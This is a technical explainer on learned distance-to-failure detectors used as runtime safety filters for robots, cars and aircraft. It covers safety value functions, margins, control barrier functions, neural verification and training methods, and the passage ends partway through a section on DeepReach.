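# Learned distance-to-failure detectors as runtime safety margins

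## What is a distance-to-failure gate?

A distance-to-failure gate is a safety mechanism that sits between a controller and the machine it controls. The controller may be a person, a conventional program or a neural network, and it proposes an action many times a second. Before the machine carries out each action, a *detector* estimates how far the action would leave it from a state it must never enter, such as a collision. If the estimate exceeds a fixed margin, written ε, the action goes through. Otherwise, a *fallback* such as braking replaces it. The detector is a neural network trained on recordings of the machine at work, usually including some failures. Robotics researchers tend to call this arrangement a safety filter. Aerospace engineers, who built versions of it well before any used a neural network, call it run time assurance.

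### Failed states and doomed states

Suppose a car rolls towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Its state consists of its distance d to the wall and its speed v towards it. The *failure set* contains the states that must never occur, which here are those with d below zero, where the bumper has gone into the wall. A *margin function* assigns each state a number that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. Many functions qualify, but the usual choice, according to Hsu, Hu and Fisac's review of the field, *The Safety Filter* (2023), is the signed distance. This is the distance to the nearest failed state or, if the state is already in the failure set, the distance back out with a minus sign. For the car, the signed distance is d.

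At 2 m/s, the car needs v²/2a = 0.5 m to stop. At 0.3 m from the wall it has not failed, and its margin is +0.3, but full braking would only slow it to about 1.3 m/s before it hits. It is already in the *unsafe set*, the states from which no action can avert failure. This set contains the failure set and a strip in front of the wall whose depth grows with the square of the speed, from half a metre at 2 m/s to two metres at 4 m/s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses a more extreme version of this example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

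To tell doomed states from safe ones, a detector has to look past the present distance. The *safety value function* V does this. It is the smallest margin the system will ever reach from a given state if it does its best to avoid failure:

> V(x) = the maximum, over all ways of acting, of the minimum of g(x₀), g(x₁), g(x₂), …

where g is the margin function and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the states that follow from x. The braking car allows an exact answer. While it moves towards the wall, V = d − v²/2a. At 0.8 m the present distance is 0.8 and V is 0.3, because the car can still stop 0.3 m short. At 0.3 m, V is −0.2: without a wall in the way, the car would come to rest 0.2 m beyond where the wall stands. For a car at rest, V and d are the same number, and the gap between them opens with speed.

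The same gap appears in tasks where nobody can write a formula for it. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) simulated a robot arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. The researchers trained one network to recognise a fallen block and another to approximate V, then ran both on a sequence of actions that they knew would end in failure. The first network's output turned negative only at the last step, number 28, when the blocks were on their sides. The second network's output turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. For half the sequence, the first network detected no failure even though the robot could no longer prevent one.

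A yes-or-no label for doomed states would, in principle, be enough to run a gate, but a number leaves room for a margin and makes training easier, since near misses also provide information. The reason for using a number goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit problems at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. According to Hsu and colleagues, Isaacs showed that the question "does the pursuer catch the evader?" can be replaced with "how close does the pursuer get?", and that the best strategies for the second are also best for the first.

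### The rule

Let a be the proposed action, x′ the state that the action is predicted to lead to, and s the detector's score. The gate is one line:

> execute a if s(x′) > ε; otherwise execute the fallback.

Nakamura and colleagues use this rule with a learned V as the score. A *world model* predicts x′. This network takes a compressed version of the current camera image (the *latent*) and an action, and outputs the next latent. They set ε to 0.4 in the block task and to 0.3 on a real arm, where the gate ran 15 times a second. In theory, ε could be zero if V were exact, but they note that practitioners choose a positive value to allow for numerical error and delay.

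Now put the gate on the car. Say it checks every tenth of a second, ε is 0.05 m, and the driver means to hold 2 m/s all the way. At 0.8 m, one more step at that speed leads to 0.6 m, where V is 0.1, so the gate lets it pass. At 0.6 m the next step leads to 0.4 m, where V is −0.1. The gate refuses and the brakes come on. If they stay on, the car stops 0.1 m from the wall. (Engineers call a gate *latched* if it holds the fallback until some release condition, and *unlatched* if it hands control back as soon as the score recovers.)

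A gate with the same ε that uses present distance as its score does much worse. It accepts the steps to 0.4 m and 0.2 m, since both distances exceed 0.05, and refuses only the next one. Braking from 0.2 m, the car hits the wall at about 1.5 m/s. A margin of half a metre would have prevented the collision at this speed, but the gate would need two metres at 4 m/s and only three centimetres at 0.5 m/s. Any fixed distance is therefore too short for a fast car or longer than necessary for a slow one.

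### Margins and monitors before neural networks

Engineers routinely keep systems a margin away from known hazards. For example, an aircraft on approach flies well above its stall speed. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) describes how designers identify hazardous states, put safety margins around them, and fit sensors that detect when the system enters a margin. Its example for an automated vehicle is a separation of at least 2 m from pedestrians, cyclists and stationary obstacles.

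A run time assurance system can also intervene. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with this incident, and the logic they describe is close to that of the braking car. The system doesn't rely on altitude alone, but projects the path a recovery would follow and triggers the recovery when that path, with a buffer added, meets the terrain.

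Such systems commonly use the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified does the normal work, a monitor watches for imminent violations, and a switch hands control to a simple backup when the monitor detects one. Civil aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and engineers often cannot rigorously prove anything close to that for a large neural controller. Simplex makes such a proof unnecessary if the monitor and backup are sound, because the safety argument then does not depend on the controller. Engineers can also replace the controller with a more complicated one without making the safety argument harder.

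A learned detector undercuts this argument because it moves the unverified part into the monitor. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) questions whether engineers can define even a conventional monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component being monitored. Hsu and colleagues write that neural value functions have proved useful in practice, but that the filters built on them "come with no guarantees" unless something else provides them.

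### Why use a network at all

The main reason to accept that drawback is that, for many failures, nobody knows how to write a formula by hand. Collision is easier because it only requires measuring the distance between two shapes. In a hardware experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, a robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A formula for "about to spill" would have to cover the soft bag, the gripper, the table and every sweet, but the robot had only two cameras and readings of its own position, and it could not see the sweets inside the bag. People can immediately recognise a spill in a photograph, so the researchers recorded 1,300 trajectories and labelled the images by hand. The arm moved randomly in 1,000 of these, picked the bag up cleanly in 150 and spilled sweets in the other 150. A network learned the failure set from the labels.

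They then put the gate in front of a policy that had learned to lift the bag from the wrong end. Spills fell from about 73% of 15 runs without the gate to about 26% with it, and three of the four remaining failures lost a single sweet. The sample is small and the policy still spilled often, but it is hard to say what hand-written rule could have been used instead.

The other obstacle is the number of state variables. When the equations of motion and the failure set are both known, one can compute V on a grid over all states, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. A camera image gives hundreds of numbers or more, even after compression. A network can approximate V at that size, usually with methods borrowed from reinforcement learning.

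Learning the failure set also changes what the term means. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) defines the failure set as the latents that the learned margin function scores at zero or less. If the network misses a kind of spill, the gate treats that spill as outside the failure set, and no margin on V will correct this. *AnySafe* (2025) does not specify the failure set until the robot is running. An operator supplies an image of objects in a forbidden part of a table, and the arm must sweep without producing a similar scene. This is convenient, but the gate then also depends on whether the network's measure of similarity between images matches the operator's.

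### False acceptance and false refusal

A gate can err by letting a hazardous action through (a *false acceptance*) or by blocking a safe one (a *false refusal*). *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes a false acceptance in a simulated block-pouring task, with a world model trained on about 3,000 trajectories. The predicted future was too favourable, so a standard learned filter overestimated safety and intervened too late, and the robot failed.

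Detectors with similar overall accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Nakamura and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated car that had to steer around a round obstacle, a problem small enough to compute the true V for comparison. The detector that worked from images wrongly passed 0.3% of all states as safe and wrongly rejected 2.1%. A second detector, which received the car's exact position and heading, wrongly passed 1.1% and rejected 0.8%. They scored almost the same on F1, a common summary of classification accuracy, with 0.984 for the first and 0.987 for the second. But the second detector missed more than three times as many doomed states despite having better information, so the image-based detector looks like the better choice for a safety gate.

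False refusals can also severely limit what a robot gets done. In the block-lifting task, the same researchers tried a rival detector that scores the risk of failure, so a lower threshold is stricter. Halving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 28% to 22%. But the share of runs in which the robot neither toppled a block nor lifted the green one rose from 4% to 70%.

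When people can switch a gate off, false refusals can cause the failures it is meant to prevent. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore needed to know when an intervention starts to feel like a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Hobbs and colleagues point out that lift doors need the opposite balance, since failing to detect a person in the doorway is far worse than reopening when no one is there.

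### The fallback

The discussion so far assumes that the fallback works, but it may fall short of V, which describes the best that any policy could do. The score therefore has to describe what the actual fallback can achieve. Suppose the car's emergency brake manages only 2 m/s² on a wet road, so the car now needs a metre to stop. At 0.8 m from the wall, a detector that assumes dry-road braking still gives a score of +0.3. If the gate then refuses the next action, it hands control to a brake that can't stop the car before the wall.

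Learned fallbacks show the same shortfall. Nakamura and colleagues started a simulated car from 250 states in which a perfect controller would have avoided the obstacle. The fallback that used images avoided it from 240 of those states, and the one that used the car's exact position and heading avoided it from 246.

A fallback also needs a safe state to end in. A car can usually stop and stay stopped, but an aeroplane in flight has to keep moving, so engineers give it a holding circle in clear air. Hsu and colleagues argue that every safety filter relies on a fallback, whether or not its designer specified one, and that the filter keeps that fallback available from one step to the next.

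Refusing the proposed action can sometimes be dangerous. If a lorry is following close behind, a car that brakes hard to avoid a wall may be hit by the lorry. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The automatic pull-up must not start during aerial refuelling or landing, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly or with its nose too high relative to the airflow. In those conditions the system leaves the pilot in control, even if the ground is approaching.

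## What does a margin of ε guarantee, and under which conditions?

Even when the fallback works, the gate acts on a learned estimate, which is always somewhat wrong. The margin ε is there to absorb this error. A one-line proof shows that it does, but only under a condition that is hard to meet and even harder to check.

### The claim and its proof

Let m(x) be the true value that the detector estimates and s(x) its score. Suppose the two never differ by more than e:

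> |s(x) − m(x)| ≤ e for every state x that the gate scores.

If the detector's score s(x) exceeds the true value m(x) by at most e, then a gate with ε ≥ e accepts only states whose true value is positive. The gate accepts x only if s(x) > ε, so m(x) ≥ s(x) − e > ε − e ≥ 0.

What this claim guarantees depends on m. If m is the signed distance, every accepted state lies outside the failure set, but failure may already be unavoidable, as it is for the car at 0.3 m. If m is the safety value function V, accepted states also lie outside the unsafe set, and the claim extends from one step to the whole run. Suppose V is positive now. If the gate accepts the next action, V is positive at the next state, by the claim. If the gate rejects it, the fallback takes the best avoiding action, which never lowers V because V is already the smallest margin along the best path. V therefore stays positive in both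 cases, and the same argument applies at each later step.

For the guarantee to hold, e has to be small, the run has to start from a state where V is positive, the fallback has to perform as well as V implies, and each action has to lead where the model predicts. Nothing may go wrong between checks either, a caution Hsu and colleagues raise about any reasoning in discrete time steps.

Only overestimates are dangerous, but underestimates reduce performance. With ε and e both at 0.15 m, the gate may reject states whose true value is as high as 0.3 m.

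The bound has to hold for every state the gate scores, so a low average error on a test set is not enough. A gate that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If the detector overestimates by more than ε on one check in 10,000, that happens three or four times an hour, even if its average error is a centimetre. Most of these errors are harmless because the car is far from a wall. But close to the wall, where the gate should refuse, only actions with inflated scores get through, and a controller that keeps trying to move forward has repeated chances to get an action approved by mistake.

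### What ε has to cover

Estimation error is only part of the budget. Suppose the car's detector estimates the distance to the wall to within 0.15 m, and the gate scores the latest measurement rather than the predicted next state. At 2 m/s and ten checks a second, the car travels 0.2 m before the next check, and it then needs 0.5 m to stop. So ε has to be 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.85 m. A better choice of score removes some of these terms:

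| What the gate scores | Estimation error | Travel between checks | Stopping distance | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance now | 0.15 m | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 0.85 m |
| V now | 0.15 m | 0.2 m | in V | 0.35 m |
| V at the predicted next state | 0.15 m | in the prediction | in V | 0.15 m |

At 4 m/s, the first row grows to 2.55 m and the last stays at 0.15 m.

The terms that V absorbs still matter, because any mistake about speed or brakes now counts as estimation error. If the car is doing 2.1 m/s when the speedometer shows 2.0, and the brakes manage 3.5 m/s² instead of 4, it needs 0.63 m to stop instead of 0.5 m. The 0.13 m difference would use up nearly all of the 0.15 m. A detector that works from compressed images also needs extra margin for information lost in compression.

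Map updates add another travel term, since maps usually update more slowly than the control loop runs. In *ORN-CBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025) calculate this term for a learned safety filter tested on a ground robot and a quadcopter. A robot with top speed v that gets a new map every t seconds can travel v·t on an old one, and an obstacle can appear that far inside the edge of the new map. Their simulated quadcopter flew at up to 2 m/s along each axis and got five maps a second, so it could travel 0.4 m along an axis between maps. The map reached 3 m ahead, so an obstacle could first appear at 2.6 m, and a quadcopter that can decelerate at 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the map reached only 2 m, the quadcopter could already be in the unsafe set when the obstacle appeared, and no choice of ε would help.

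On the real ground robot, the score sometimes fell slightly below zero. Derajić and colleagues attribute this to measurement noise and a mismatch between the model and the robot, and say that a small buffer zone prevented collisions.

### A worst case from samples

We can't test a detector on every state, but we can sometimes bound its error between tested states. This requires a limit on how quickly the score can change. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than L·r. The signed distance d has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because moving one metre brings the wall at most one metre closer.

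Take any state x, and let xᵢ be the nearest tested state, a distance r away, where the detector's error was eᵢ. Going from s(x) to d(x) by way of xᵢ gives

> |s(x) − d(x)| ≤ |s(x) − s(xᵢ)| + |s(xᵢ) − d(xᵢ)| + |d(xᵢ) − d(x)| ≤ L·r + eᵢ + r.

So the error at x is at most eᵢ + (L + 1)·r. If the error at the sample is 0.02, the network has L = 1.5, and every state is within 0.05 of a sample, the bound is 0.02 + 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.145, just inside the car's budget of 0.15 m. The gaps between samples contribute 0.125 of this, so even a network with no error on the test set would have a bound of 0.125.

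For a detector that estimates V, V's Lipschitz constant replaces the 1, and it must account for changes in speed as well as position. At 2 m/s, an extra 0.1 m/s lowers the car's V by about 5 cm.

The network's constant L is also hard to find. Robey, Hu and colleagues note in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* that computing it exactly is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large networks. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a valid upper limit on L, but it is usually far above the true value, which makes the bound too large as well.

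The larger problem is the number of samples. Covering a cube of side 1 with cells of side 0.1 takes 10ⁿ cells in n dimensions, which is a hundred for the car's distance and speed, a million for six variables and 10⁵⁰ for fifty. The distance from the centre of a cell to its corners also grows with n. With one sample at the centre of each cell, the farthest point is 0.05·√n away, or 0.07 for n = 2 and 0.35 for n = 50. With the same L and eᵢ, the error bound on the distance to failure then grows from 0.2 to 0.9, which is almost the side of the cube, even with all 10⁵⁰ samples.

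The argument can still work in some applications because a machine visits only a small part of its state space. Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, apply it at run time to a simulated flexible aircraft wing. Their filter keeps a database of steps known to be safe, blends the actions from the nearest ones, and uses Lipschitz constants to bound how far the outcome can stray. If the current state is too far from anything in the database, the system retrains on that state to find a valid action. This adds computation at a bad moment, though they expect dense training data to make retraining very rare. The proof also assumes that increasing a control input always moves the wing further in the same direction, which they concede may fail for strongly nonlinear systems.

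### Limiting how fast the score may fall

So far the score has had to be nearly right everywhere. A *control barrier function* has to meet a different requirement. It is a function h that is negative throughout the failure set and that, wherever it is not negative, the system can keep from falling too fast:

> for every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some available action gives dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, usually a constant times h. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts with h ≥ 0 and always takes actions that obey this limit therefore never reaches the failure set. The idea goes back to a theorem Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. The value of h need not match any distance, so a network can estimate V badly and still be a valid barrier. According to Hsu and colleagues, V is itself a valid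 barrier wherever it is differentiable.

Suppose the car uses V as its barrier h, and h may fall by at most 2h per second. At a steady 2 m/s, h falls by 2 m each second, so the car can hold its speed only while h is at least 1 m, which is 1.5 m from the wall. After that it has to brake, gently at first. If it is still moving at 2 m/s when h is 0.5 m, braking at 2 m/s² satisfies the condition. It needs the full 4 m/s² only at h = 0.

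A filter built this way looks for the action that meets the condition and is closest to the proposed one. For many machines this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly, and Derajić and colleagues solve it 200 times a second. This filter controls the machine more smoothly than the one-line gate does. Hsu and colleagues note that the gate can switch back and forth near the boundary and make the machine move erratically.

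Robey and colleagues give conditions under which a barrier learned from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver, provably holds between the samples too. They assume known equations of motion. They draw a ball of radius r around every recorded state, and the union of these balls is the region where the filter may operate. This region must lie outside the failure set. Around it they place a thin layer of states that they treat as forbidden, whether or not those states are unsafe.

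The network must then satisfy several conditions at the samples, each with a slack γ that can differ between conditions. In the forbidden layer, h must be at most −γ. At expert states well inside the region, h must be at least γ. At every expert state, the expert's action must satisfy the barrier condition with slack of at least γ.

The slack γ ensures that each condition also holds between samples, provided the samples are close enough together. If every point of the forbidden layer is within r of a sample, h is at most −γ + L·r there, which is negative if r is less than γ/L. The barrier condition holds throughout the expert region for the same reason, with its own Lipschitz constant in place of L. In effect, γ is a margin that the designer applies during training, much as ε is a margin at run time.

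If h is high at one sample and low at its neighbour, it must be steep between them, and a steep h needs denser samples. Robey and colleagues therefore don't require h to be high at the expert states closest to the forbidden layer, which can leave a smaller safe set. The expert recordings should also show how to move away from danger, because the experts' actions serve as the proof that a safe action exists.

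They checked all the conditions in an example with two state variables. No point of the forbidden layer was more than about 0.033 from a sample, and h had to be −0.3 or lower at the samples, so any slope below 9 was enough to keep h negative throughout the layer. Here h was a weighted sum of 200 random features, not a deep network. They used the slope at each sample as the local Lipschitz constant, although the proof requires the steepest slope anywhere in the surrounding ball.

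A harder example, with six state variables, put two aircraft on a collision course and used a network with two layers of 64 neurons. One version of the network was trained on flights by a conventional controller, and the other on flights by people using a web simulator. Both versions kept the aircraft apart for every starting position tested. The paper reports simulated flights for this example but no check of the conditions, so the results are evidence that the method works in practice but don't show that the proof applies.

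### Verifying a finished network

Another approach is to train the network first and then try to prove that it meets the barrier conditions at every state. The proof matters because a network can reach zero training loss and still violate the barrier condition almost everywhere outside its training points (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2024, *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*).

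Their verifier divides the state space into boxes. For each box, it computes upper and lower bounds on the network's output, on its slope and on the system's motion. If the worst combination of these bounds satisfies the conditions, the box passes. If not, the verifier splits the box and checks the smaller boxes, down to a minimum size. The centres of any boxes that still fail go into the training set, and training resumes.

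For a pendulum with two state variables and a network of 36 neurons, the whole process took about 20 minutes. Afterwards, the network satisfied the barrier condition at all one million test points. A comparison network, trained on a million points without verification, violated the condition at about 13 of the test points. A test on 10,000 random points would probably have found no violations.

Wang and colleagues also tried satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), in which a solver searches for a state that breaks the exact conditions. SMT had not certified a network for the pendulum after 90 minutes and 100 rounds of training, and they estimate that it is practical only for networks of up to around 20 neurons. Their own method is faster because it uses bounds that are looser than the true values, so a network may be valid even when a box fails the check.

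*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue et al., 2025) removes that ambiguity for ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is linear on each of many flat-sided regions. The barrier holds exactly when the system's motion never points towards lower h anywhere on the boundary h = 0, so the verifier checks only the regions that the boundary crosses. It finds one and then moves from neighbour to neighbour along the boundary. Because the condition is exact, the verifier can disprove a barrier as well as prove one. A network with 36 ReLU neurons can have up to 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) regions, though the boundary crosses only some of them. The method also assumes a system with no free choice of action, so it could certify a gate's fallback but not the range of actions the gate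 allows the main controller.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) set out to verify that freedom, among other properties. They require h to be negative at every state in the failure set. At every other state, either h must be negative or some available action must meet the barrier condition. Within each small region of the state space, they bound the network, its slope and the equations of motion above and below by linear functions, which makes the check much easier. If the linear check passes, the original condition holds. The method works with a wide range of activation functions, and they report verifying larger networks than SMT-based methods can.

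This progress is more in the size of network that can be verified than in the size of system. Vertovec and colleagues name both as bottlenecks, and their method, like Wang's, still has to divide up the state space. Wang and colleagues state that the computation their method needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The pendulum has two, and a compressed camera image has hundreds. Nothing in this work from 2024 and 2025 suggests that anyone could verify a camera-based detector this way.

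All three methods also assume continuous time, as if the controller could react at every instant. Real controllers act at intervals, and Wang and colleagues call this gap an open question. A verified barrier therefore still needs some allowance for what happens between checks.

### Building part of the guarantee into the network

Some errors can be ruled out without verification. The smallest margin a system will ever reach can't be larger than the one it has now, so V never exceeds the signed distance. Derajić and colleagues use this fact to constrain their network. They compute the distance d directly from a map of the surroundings, and the network learns only how much to subtract:

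> h(x) = d(x) − r(x), with r(x) ≥ 0.

Here r is the learned residual, not the spacing of samples. The network's last step is the function log(1 + eᶻ), which is positive for any z. A state inside an obstacle on the map therefore gets a negative score whatever the weights are, so the network's safe set cannot overlap the observed failure set.

There is no such guarantee for the unsafe set. At 0.3 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the correct residual is 0.5 m. If the network outputs 0.2 m, the score is +0.1 and the gate lets the car continue even though it can no longer stop in time. The constraint prevents the detector from overestimating the present distance, but the network still has to learn the stopping distance, and it can be as wrong about that as any other network. The guarantee also covers only obstacles on the map. Derajić and colleagues assume a static scene and exclude objects that suddenly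 emerge from behind others.

A large network takes each new map as input and outputs the weights of a small network, which then computes the residual at every control step. Training required computing V on a grid for each of 20,000 maps for the ground robot and 16,000 for the quadcopter, so the usual limit of about six state variables applies.

With this filter, the ground robot reached its goal in all ten hardware runs. Three other planners, also tested in ten runs each, succeeded 20%, 40% and 70% of the time, and the best of them also used a learned approximation of V. A simpler version of the filter that learned V directly, without the constraint, also succeeded in all ten runs. The experiment therefore supports using a learned V as a filter, but it can't show whether the constraint made the robot safer.

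### What a wide margin costs

If the worst-case error is large or unknown, the obvious response is to raise ε. In a system with few variables, this can exclude only a small share of the safe states. Suppose the safe states form a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions and the gate refuses everything within 0.05 of the surface. The gate then accepts a ball of radius 0.95, so it refuses a share 1 − 0.95ⁿ of the safe volume. This is about 10% for n = 2, 26% for n = 6 and 92% for n = 50. Refusing only 10% in 50 dimensions would require a margin of about 0.002, and the worst-case error could be no larger than that.

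Real safe sets are not balls, and a machine that stays in the middle of its safe set loses less than these figures suggest. Still, smaller experiments show the same trade-off. Wang and colleagues added a small slack in training, which made the barrier conditions easier to satisfy but the safe set smaller. In their simulation, a robot learning to reach a goal with a learned barrier as a filter had no collisions and at first did better than an unfiltered robot. It later settled at a lower reward because the filter also kept it out of some safe states. In the aircraft example, the barriers that Robey and colleagues learned kept the two aircraft further apart than a hand-derived barrier did, although the aircraft did not collide with that barrier either.

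At the extreme, a robot that never moves is perfectly safe. Hsu and colleagues describe self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp because they couldn't find a safe enough gap to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

Part of the excess margin comes from using the same ε in all conditions. If a detector is accurate to 0.02 m in clear weather and 0.15 m in fog, the margin has to be 0.15 m in both unless the gate can distinguish them.

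## How is distance to failure learned?

The meaning of a detector's output depends on what researchers train the network to match. An output of 0.4 may be an estimate of 40 cm from one detector but a unitless number from another. Some methods train on measured distances, others only on labels such as "spilled" and "not spilled", and one needs no labels because it uses the equations of motion.

### Regression on known distances

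The most direct method needs states whose distance to failure is already known. The network scores each state, and training reduces the squared difference between score and distance:

> loss = average of (s(xᵢ) − dᵢ)²

where dᵢ is the known distance at state xᵢ. The score is then an estimated distance in the units of the labels. If these are metres, an ε of 0.15 is 15 cm.

A simulator can supply any number of such labels because it stores the position of every object. For a car avoiding a round obstacle, the signed distance is the distance to the obstacle's centre minus its radius. Other margin functions have the right sign but a different scale. When Nakamura and colleagues tested their camera-based filter on a simulated car, they trained the comparison detector on the squared distance to the centre minus the squared radius. With a radius of 0.5 m, this margin is 0.11 at 0.1 m from the obstacle,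 which is close to the actual distance, but 0.75 at 0.5 m. A margin of 0.3 corresponds to a clearance of only 0.24 m.

A network can also be trained by regression to predict V, so that its score accounts for stopping distance. Derajić and colleagues trained their network this way, using values of V they had computed on a grid.

For many failures, such as a bag of sweets spilling, nobody can measure a distance for the detector to learn from. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, points out that people can mark an image as failed or not failed far more easily than they can say how close it is to failure.

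### Classification of safe and failed examples

With only those marks to go on, researchers can train a classifier and use its raw score as the margin. Nakamura and colleagues did this in 2025 with a *hinge loss*:

> loss = average over safe examples of max(0, c − s(x)) + average over failed examples of max(0, c + s(x))

Here c is a positive constant. A safe example adds nothing to the loss if its score is at least c, and a failed example adds nothing if its score is at most −c. Without c, a network could reach zero loss by giving every state a score of zero.

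This loss trains the sign of the score but barely constrains its size. For example, a bag lying flat on the table and a bag tilted so far that the first sweet is about to drop both get the label "safe", because nothing has spilled in either image. Scoring the flat bag 0.8 and the tilted one 8 satisfies the loss just as well as scoring the flat bag 8 and the tilted one 0.8.

Doubling every score changes no labels and leaves a loss of zero at zero, but it makes every state appear twice as far from failure. With ε at 0.4, a gate that rejected a state scoring 0.3 would accept the same state at 0.6. An ε chosen for one classifier therefore can't be reused for another, even one trained on the same images. Higher scores may still tend to indicate safer states, since network outputs often vary smoothly between examples, but the loss doesn't require it. Turning the score into a probability of failure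 requires a separate calibration step.

### The safety Bellman equation

A classifier of spills scores only the present state. The safety value function V looks ahead, but its definition covers every possible future, and no one can list them all. Fortunately, V also obeys a relation between each state and the next, called the safety Bellman equation:

> V(x) = min{ g(x), max over actions of V(x′) }

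where g is the margin function and x′ is the state that the action leads to. The smallest margin from now on is either the present one or the smallest one after the best next action, whichever is lower.

Suppose a system is in state A, where the margin is 3, and can move to B or D. State B has a margin of 2 but leads only to C, a failed state with a margin of −1 that the system can't leave. State D has a margin of 1, and the system stays there. Working backwards, we get V(C) = −1 and V(D) = 1. Then V(B) = min{2, −1} = −1, so failure is unavoidable from B, even though B has a higher present margin than D. And V(A) = min{3, max(−1, 1)} = 1, because the system can still go to D.

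For larger systems, researchers train V by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the long-run result of each action by trial and error. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so many good steps can outweigh one failure. Here the long-run result is a minimum over the steps, so good steps can't make up for a failure. One network, the critic, scores a state and an action together. For each recorded step, the training program computes the right-hand side of the equation, using the critic's current score for the next step, and moves the critic's output towards that value. A second network, the actor, learns to choose the action that the critic scores highest, and after training it serves as the fallback.

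The equation as it stands is a poor training target, because it has more than one solution. For state D it reads V(D) = min{1, V(D)}, which is true of any value up to 1. If the critic starts with a score of 0 for D, the target is also 0, and the error never shrinks. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, removed this obstacle by mixing in some of the present margin:

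> V(x) = (1 − γ)·g(x) + γ·min{ g(x), max over actions of V(x′) }

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an initial score of 0 for D becomes 0.1, then 0.19, and approaches 1. Each full update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so there is only one solution. This solution approaches the original V as γ approaches 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version for systems with a disturbance, such as wind, that always pushes in the worst direction.

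For a gate, the discount has an awkward side effect. The present margin is never lower than the minimum it is mixed with, so discounting can raise the value but never lower it:

| State | Own margin | V | V with γ = 0.9 | V with γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | −1 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ at 0.6, B gets a positive score even though it is certain to fail one step later. With a higher γ, the same error occurs only when the failure is further away. Suppose the margin is 1 at every step until an unavoidable failure k steps ahead, where it is −1. The discounted value is then 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive whenever the failure is seven or more steps away. With γ = 0.995, which Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues used on a real arm, the failure must be at least 139 steps away, or about nine seconds at 15 steps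 a second. So ε has to cover the effect of the discount as well as the network's errors. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) describes the same problem with some earlier discounts and proposes one that does not move the zero boundary.

The meaning of a learned value also depends on which policy the robot is assumed to follow. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) trains a critic on the lowest margin along the path that the robot's own policy will take. If that policy goes from A to B, this value is −1 at A, although V(A) is 1. A negative score is therefore a warning that the current policy will fail, but another policy might still avoid the failure.

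Training such a critic requires many examples of failure. Ahmed and Begum collected them in a simulated copy of the scene, without risk to the robot. They built the copy from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes, then ran the policy in it roughly 500 times per task while shifting objects and adding noise. About 40% of the runs failed.

### DeepReach

When the equations of motion are known, a network can learn V without any recorded runs. As the time between steps shrinks towards zero, the safety Bellman equation becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which relates the slope of V to the way the system moves. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, use this equation itself as the training signal. They define V(x, t) as the smallest margin between time t and a fixed end time T if the system does its best. It satisfies

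> min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, t), g(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = g(x).

H is the rate at which V changes as the state moves, if the system takes the action that is best for V. Where wind or another vehicle may interfere, H is that rate under the worst interference.

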